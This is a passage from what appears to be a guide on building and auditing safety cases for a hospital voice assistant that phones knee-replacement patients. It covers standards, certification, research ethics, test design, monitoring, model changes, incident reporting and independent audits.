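No certificate shows that a voice assistant meets all the guidelines. WHO and the World Medical Association don't certify products, and the certificate that developed from the American guidance is for hospitals. Some duties also depend on both the developer and the hospital. For example, a developer can build an assistant that transfers urgent calls within seconds, but only the hospital can make sure that a nurse answers.

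A developer can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The railway, nuclear and offshore oil industries have used safety cases for decades. Test reports alone aren't a safety case, because the reader still has to work out what the tests were meant to show and which dangers nobody tested for.

### Building the argument

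A supplier can build the case in five steps:

1. State the intended use.
2. List the hazards, meaning the ways in which the assistant could contribute to harm.
3. Turn each requirement into a claim that a test could prove false.
4. Attach the evidence for and against each claim.
5. Name the people who accept the risk that remains.

For the knee-replacement assistant, the intended use might be to phone English-speaking adults three times after a planned operation, ask set questions and report possible complications to a nurse on duty. Stating the use this narrowly leaves the supplier less to prove, but a hospital can't then extend the calls to hip patients or Spanish speakers without more evidence.

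The nurses who already make these calls are probably the best people to identify hazards, because they know how patients play down symptoms. The list of hazards should include harm that can happen when the software works as designed. For example, a patient may feel so reassured by a friendly call that she ignores a new symptom the next day.

A developer should make claims that test results could contradict, such as "Every patient who asks for a nurse speaks to one the same day," rather than "The assistant respects autonomy." The evidence for each claim should identify the version of the assistant and include failed tests.

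Someone at the supplier normally needs to sign a document accepting the remaining risk of the product, and someone at the hospital needs to sign one accepting the remaining risk of using it there. The patient bears most of the risk but doesn't sign either document. Both signatories should have the authority to refuse.

### What the usual documents can prove

Suppliers often already have some of the material for a safety case, in documents written for other purposes.

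| Document | Version | Who prepares or checks it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | ISO 14971:2019 | Supplier | Which dangers the supplier considered and how it reduced them |
| Clinical safety case for England | DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, both from 2018 | Supplier and hospital | Why each considers the risk acceptable |
| Applied Model Card | Draft | Supplier | What the supplier discloses about uses, tests and limits |
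| Impact assessment | ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives general guidance | Supplier or hospital | Which effects on people they considered |
| Security reports | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 for management; penetration tests vary | Outside auditors and testers | Which protections existed, and which attacks failed |
| AI management certificate | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Outside auditor | That the company has a system for managing its AI work |

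ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer estimates each risk, reduces it where necessary and checks whether the change has created a new danger. To reduce a risk, the manufacturer first tries to make the design safer, then adds protective measures such as alarms, and then provides warnings and training. An assistant that asks about breathlessness, a possible symptom of a blood clot, is therefore better than one that relies on a leaflet about clots. The standard lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable, so a manufacturer can record every hazard and still accept too much risk.

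NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes both standards as mandatory for health IT systems before they are used in patient care. Shahidipour (2026) explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. A manufacturer must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer. It gives each hospital that deploys the product a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report, and the hospital then assesses the risks of using the product on its own wards and phone lines.

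NHS England's *Clinical Safety* calls for a log that covers each hazard from discovery to monitoring, with dates or version numbers. A reader can then check whether the supplier rated a risk as low before or after the test meant to justify that rating.

Both English standards predate the use of LLMs in clinics. NHS England is reviewing them, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026. According to the Safety Critical Systems Club, the review should bring them up to date with AI and other changes in technology. Suppliers should work to the 2018 versions until new ones replace them.

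A model card is a short standard description of an AI product. The *Applied Model Card Template* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has spaces for the test data, the validation method and any need for patients' consent. CHAI's example for suppliers to copy describes software that looks for bleeding in brain scans (CHAI's *Applied Model Card*). A card for a voice assistant would also need details such as which accents the testers used and how often the assistant misheard the name of a medicine.

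An impact assessment covers effects beyond physical injury, such as deaf patients losing their follow-up calls or the hospital cutting nursing posts. The data protection assessment that European law requires is narrower, so it can't replace an impact assessment. Security reports are narrower still. A penetration test shows only that specific attacks failed on the days they were tried. A hospital should check whether the testers tried to talk the assistant into revealing a patient's details as well as attacking its servers.

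For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor examines how a company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and corrects problems. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one company's assistant missed ten times as many blood clots as the other's. A buyer should also read the certificate's scope, because it may cover a different office or product.

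### The Joint Commission certificate and what hospitals will ask for

In early June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI, based on its earlier guidance with CHAI. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certification is for American hospitals and health systems, not individual AI products. The assessors look at governance, data management, bias, monitoring, transparency, and training. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, announced that it was the first health network to earn the certification.

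A supplier whose assistant runs in a certified hospital therefore can't advertise the assistant as certified. The scheme will still affect suppliers, because a hospital that wants the certificate has to show how it checks the products it buys.

Hospitals are likely to take their questions from CHAI's governance playbooks, which came out on 27 May. The playbooks cover eight areas, including risk assessment and the management of outside suppliers, and offer a way to prepare for the certification. More than 150 health AI leaders contributed to them, according to CHAI (2026). *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), CHAI's July presentation for community clinics, recommends an inventory of suppliers' AI, contract terms on transparency, yearly reviews, and the rights to audit a supplier and to leave the contract.

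The same presentation includes a tool for rating risk, and the knee-replacement assistant does badly on it. For closeness to the patient, the tool rates booking software as medium risk and anything that interacts directly with patients as high risk. For human review, the rating is low if an expert always checks the output before anyone acts on it, and high if nobody does. If a nurse sees only flagged calls, nobody checks the assistant's decision that a call was routine, so that decision is rated high. The hospital would probably give a third high rating for data transparency, since companies that sell access to an LLM rarely show customers its training data.

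A hospital can use these ratings to decide where to ask for more evidence. They don't measure how often the assistant fails, so an assistant rated high on all three counts could still be safer than a tired nurse doing the same work.

CHAI also brought together 15 health systems to compare how they evaluate AI before buying it. CHAI's *Case Study* (2026) reports that they asked very similar questions about validation, supporting evidence, limitations, monitoring, fit with existing work and what happens if performance changes. Evaluating one product took between two weeks and two months, and much of that time was spent chasing missing documents. Model cards helped, but the hospitals also needed to know about continuous monitoring, incident response, how the supplier was managed and how it looked after data.

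Nabla, a company that makes clinical AI software, found it already had much of the information for its model card. "It just wasn't formal," said Brittney Harrell, its head of information security. A supplier that has kept its evidence organized should be able to answer most of these questions within days.

The hardest question may be what the product contains. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that health organisations often can't see all the AI components that reach them through subcontractors and open-source software. A hospital buying the knee-replacement assistant could reasonably ask for:

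- the full safety case, including failed tests;
- the name and version of every model in the call, and the company behind each;
- results for patients like its own, with separate figures for each group;
- a trial over its own phone lines;
- notice before any of the models changes, and a way back to the old version;
- help with moving the calls to nurses or another supplier if the contract ends.

A large hospital group can make these terms a condition of purchase, but a small clinic may have to accept a standard contract. CHAI acknowledges that community clinics have limited negotiating power and suggests that they share services with their peers. Several clinics could split the cost of one set of test calls and negotiate together.

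### When is a test on patients research?

Test calls with actors put no patients at risk, so they often need no ethics review, although a study of the actors themselves might. Calls to real patients are more likely to need review. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) recommends that an ethics committee review health research that tests AI tools on people. This includes tools meant to influence how people behave, and an assistant that tells someone to fetch a nurse or call an ambulance is such a tool.

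WHO also notes that some company research, such as a study of how users respond to an experimental chatbot, may get no ethics review. The company may see the work as product improvement and never consult an ethics committee, or the committee may decide that quality control is outside its remit. There may be nobody else to check the work.

Whether work counts as research shouldn't depend on what the company calls it. The committee that reviews WHO's own projects defines research as systematic work with data that is intended to generate new knowledge and in which researchers interact with people, observe them or can identify them. By that definition, a pilot that compares the assistant's calls with nurses' calls is research, but listening to a sample of calls to keep an established service up to standard usually isn't.

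Many pilots fall between the two. A hospital may introduce the assistant to improve its service while the supplier collects the results for a journal article or an application to the FDA. The safest course is to ask the ethics committee for a written decision before the first patient call. In the United States, FDA rules require ethics review for most clinical investigations of medical devices, even when a company provides all the funding.

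Patients in a trial need more information than patients who receive an ordinary follow-up call. WHO wants researchers to explain the central role of AI in plain language, and says researchers may also need to disclose the system's known error rate and tendency to hallucinate. Researchers should also tell patients whether other companies will receive their data, whether the data will be used to train a model, and that it may be impossible to erase afterwards. WHO doesn't think patients always need an explanation of how the algorithm reaches its answers, since trials of medicines can be ethical even when nobody fully understands how the drug works.

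The committee should also ask whether the study can answer its question. WHO describes a proposed study of voice recordings from 25 adolescents with depression and related disorders. The committee reviewing that study asked who would have access to the recordings and what the company could do with the results. WHO adds that the committee could also have asked about the evidence for the hypothesis and whether 25 people were enough. If a trial phoned 25 knee-replacement patients to see whether the assistant detected clots, probably none of them would have a clot, so they would accept the trial's risks without helping to answer its question.

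Even a silent test, in which staff don't see the assistant's output, raises an ethical problem. Suppose the assistant analyses recordings of nurses' calls and flags a possible clot that the nurse missed. If the researchers keep the flag hidden to protect the experiment, they endanger the patient. They should arrange in advance for a clinician outside the study to check such flags the same day.

An ethics committee approves a study before it begins, when some risks may not be apparent. If the supplier replaces the LLM partway through, patients will be talking to an assistant that the committee never considered. The study plan should list the changes that would require the committee to review the study again.

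### Four requirements turned into evidence

The table applies this method to the knee-replacement assistant. The numbers are examples for the hospital's clinicians and patients to discuss before testing starts.

| | Requirement | Claim | Test | Pass rule | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Validate the assistant for its intended use | It misses no more than 1% of red flags | Actors present 300 different red-flag cases over ordinary phone lines | No misses | Recordings, scores from two clinicians, version numbers |
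| Privacy | Use only the data the call needs | It retrieves only the approved items from the record | 1,000 test calls, some with callers who falsely claim permission to hear more | No other item retrieved | Retrieval logs, list of approved items |
| Consent | Tell patients about the AI and let them refuse | Patients know what called them and how to reach a nurse | Staff phone 200 pilot patients the next day | 95% answer both questions correctly; every refusal leads to a nurse's call on time | Answers, consent records, times of nurses' calls |
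| Oversight | Let people intervene and stop the system | A nurse takes urgent transfers quickly, and a manager can stop all calls | Unannounced test transfers on every shift; one shutdown drill | A nurse or the on-call doctor answers within 60 seconds; new calls stop within five minutes | Phone logs, staff rota, report of the drill |

Each row covers only part of its subject. For instance, the privacy test wouldn't show whether the speech recognition firm keeps recordings. The supplier needs a separate claim about that, supported by contracts and deletion records.

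The table also shows why the supplier can't finish the safety case alone. It can run most of the accuracy and privacy tests before it has a customer, but the consent and oversight tests depend on the hospital's patients, staff and phones. A supplier that offers a complete safety case before its first visit to the hospital has probably assumed that consent and oversight will work there.

### One hazard, from the log to the launch decision

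The following example shows how a supplier and a hospital might deal with one entry in the hazard log, "the assistant treats a call with signs of a blood clot as routine". All its test results are invented.

The possible harm is death. The log lists the possible causes on separate lines because they need different remedies. Speech recognition may drop a word, the LLM may interpret "the stairs finished me off" as a joke, the patient may never mention her breathing, or the assistant may react correctly but put the call in the wrong category for the nurse.

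In the first round of tests, the assistant misses 24 of 300 cases, or 8%. At a hospital with about ten clots a year among 1,000 operations, it would miss about four patients every five years, even if every patient with a clot described their symptoms on a call. If the supplier had 100 similar customers, the assistant would miss about 80 patients a year across them.

The supplier first changes the design so that the assistant asks every patient directly about calf pain and breathlessness, and repeats each answer back. It passes unclear answers to the nurse. Software also searches the transcripts of routine calls for words such as "chest" and "puffed", so that a nurse can read any calls that contain them the same day. The hospital adds the warning signs to its discharge leaflet, which also helps patients whose symptoms begin after the call.

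With these changes, the assistant escalates 14% of routine calls instead of 10%, so the nurse gets about 420 needless transfers a year instead of 300. The hospital adds the new hazard, "nurse too busy to answer", to the log, checks the rota and decides that two or three extra calls a week are manageable.

In the second round, the assistant misses red flags in two of 300 new cases. In both, the patient's daughter was answering for her. The pass rule allows no misses, so the assistant fails, even though it found more than 99% of the red flags. The rule works like one of Hussein's safety gates, so high marks for clarity can't make up for the misses. The supplier changes the assistant so that it asks to speak to the patient herself or passes the call to a nurse.

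The assistant then passes a third round of 300 new cases. The hospital should be cautious about this result because the supplier has had three attempts. If all three versions had missed 1% of red flags, each would have had about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one passing would have been about 14%. The hospital therefore writes 300 cases of its own and keeps them from the supplier, and the assistant catches all 300. At five minutes a call, the four rounds take 100 hours, which a small team of actors could finish in a few weeks.

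The hospital also gives the same cases to its nurses, without telling them which calls are tests, and they miss nine. This is some evidence that the assistant is no worse than current practice at recognising these cases, although the actors may have been easier to understand than frightened patients.

The launch decision should state the remaining risk. If the assistant misses up to 1% of the clots that patients describe, this hospital might miss one patient in ten years. That estimate excludes patients who have no symptoms on the day of the call or who deny them. The supplier's clinical safety officer signs for the product, and the hospital's chief medical officer approves a pilot with 200 patients. A nurse will read every transcript on the same day, and any missed red flag will suspend the calls. The approval covers only patients who speak English, because nobody has tested the assistant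 in another language.

### Monitoring each group of patients

After the launch, the hospital has to check whether the safety case still holds. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest using a dashboard and, where possible, the hospital's existing quality and safety teams. They also want the hospital and supplier to settle who does the monitoring during contract discussions. If the supplier does it all, the hospital may see only the figures the supplier chooses to display.

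Suppose the hospital later extends the service to 80 Spanish-speaking patients a year, after testing it in Spanish. It would expect fewer than one clot a year among them, so it would learn almost nothing by waiting for missed clots. It can instead compare how often Spanish and English calls end before the questions about breathing, how often the assistant asks patients to repeat themselves, and how often it transfers them. If 12% of Spanish calls and 4% of English calls end early, a nurse should ring the patients whose calls ended early while the supplier looks for the cause.

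Planted test calls can provide some of the missing evidence. Each month, actors could call and describe symptoms of serious illness in every language the service supports, and in the voices of older people and people with slurred speech. The hospital should decide in advance which results would lead to a warning, a return to full review by nurses, or suspension of the service for the affected group.

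### When the underlying model changes

Because the LLM's developer can change or retire a model without notice, the supplier should record the version of every component and, where the developer allows it, keep using a fixed version. *Healthcare AI Supply Chains Need Lifecycle Risk Control* says contracts should require notice of changes to a model's design, its training data or the outside services it relies on, along with testing support and a procedure for returning to an earlier version.

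Before a planned change, the supplier reruns the critical cases. It might then run the new version on recent transcripts, without letting it affect care, and after that use it for a small share of calls. The hospital compares the results before the rest of the calls move over, and the supplier keeps the old version ready in case it has to switch back. Switching back is impossible once the LLM's developer retires the old model, so the supplier needs to start testing well before the retirement date.

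There may not be time for all this before an urgent security fix. In that case, the supplier can install the fix at once if nurses review every call until the tests are complete, or pause the service.

If the assistant is a regulated medical device, a significant change may also need the regulator's permission. The FDA can authorize some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. A manufacturer that expects to replace its assistant's LLM every few months has good reason to propose one.

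### Reporting incidents and withdrawing the assistant

If the assistant misses a red flag, the hospital should first contact the patient. It should then save the recording and logs, suspend the calls if other patients could be at risk, and inform the supplier. The supplier should warn every other hospital that uses the same version, because they may have the same fault without knowing it.

The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend a de-identified report, which the hospital can send to a federally listed Patient Safety Organization. These organizations collect such reports from many hospitals. This confidential report doesn't replace the reports that are compulsory for medical devices. American hospitals must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have contributed to a death, and manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries to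 the FDA.

The supplier should also update the safety case after every incident, because it may have underestimated how likely the hazard was or missed a cause. If investigators blame "user error" and leave the hazard log unchanged, the next patient who describes her symptoms the same way may get the same result.

CHAI's playbooks advise hospitals to set criteria in advance for retiring an AI tool. For the knee-replacement assistant, these might include a second missed clot from the same cause, a supplier that refuses an audit, or an LLM that nobody can keep at a tested version. When the hospital withdraws the assistant, nurses take over the calls, and patients need to know who will ring them. The supplier then returns or deletes the patients' data, except for records still needed for an investigation or legal claim.

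### Why outsiders should check the file

Suppliers write most safety cases, and they want to sell the product. The hospital's managers may have promised savings to their board. Either group can decide the assistant is safe before looking at the evidence and still produce a long, tidy safety case.

This has happened in industries with much more experience of safety cases. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the official review of 2009. He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for decades. An independent adviser had also failed to examine the work properly.

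WHO's report on research ethics describes a similar problem with an AI tool in health care. A large American health records company used its own patient records to develop and test a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals used the model widely. Independent researchers later found that it had missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while sending alerts for nearly one in five of all hospitalised patients. The company disputed the findings but later released a new version that changed the data the model used and the definition of when sepsis begins.

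An outside audit makes such failures harder to miss if the auditor does more than read the supplier's file. For a voice assistant, the auditor should write its own test cases, call the assistant itself and review the tests the supplier failed. The hospital or a group of hospitals should choose the auditor, because one that depends on the supplier for its next job has a reason to be lenient.

Publishing the audit results lets other people check the auditor's work. A useful report would give the version tested, the number of red-flag cases, how many the assistant missed, and the results for each group of patients. WHO notes that few developers publish their validation results, and that only 65 randomised trials of AI in medical settings appeared between 2020 and 2022.

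Suppliers can reasonably object that audits cost money, which is hardest on small companies, and that a rival could train its assistant to pass any test cases that become public. Auditors can avoid the second problem by publishing the results and keeping the cases secret. Trade secrets are a weaker objection, since a hospital can learn how many clots an assistant missed without seeing the supplier's code. Harrell, of Nabla, also says that transparency doesn't mean giving away intellectual property.

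Voluntary publication can also make a supplier that reports two missed clots look worse than a competitor that reports nothing, even if the competitor's assistant missed twenty. WHO has called for compulsory published audits, which would solve this, but few governments have acted. Until they do, hospitals can require the same figures from every company that bids for a contract and reject any bid that leaves them out.
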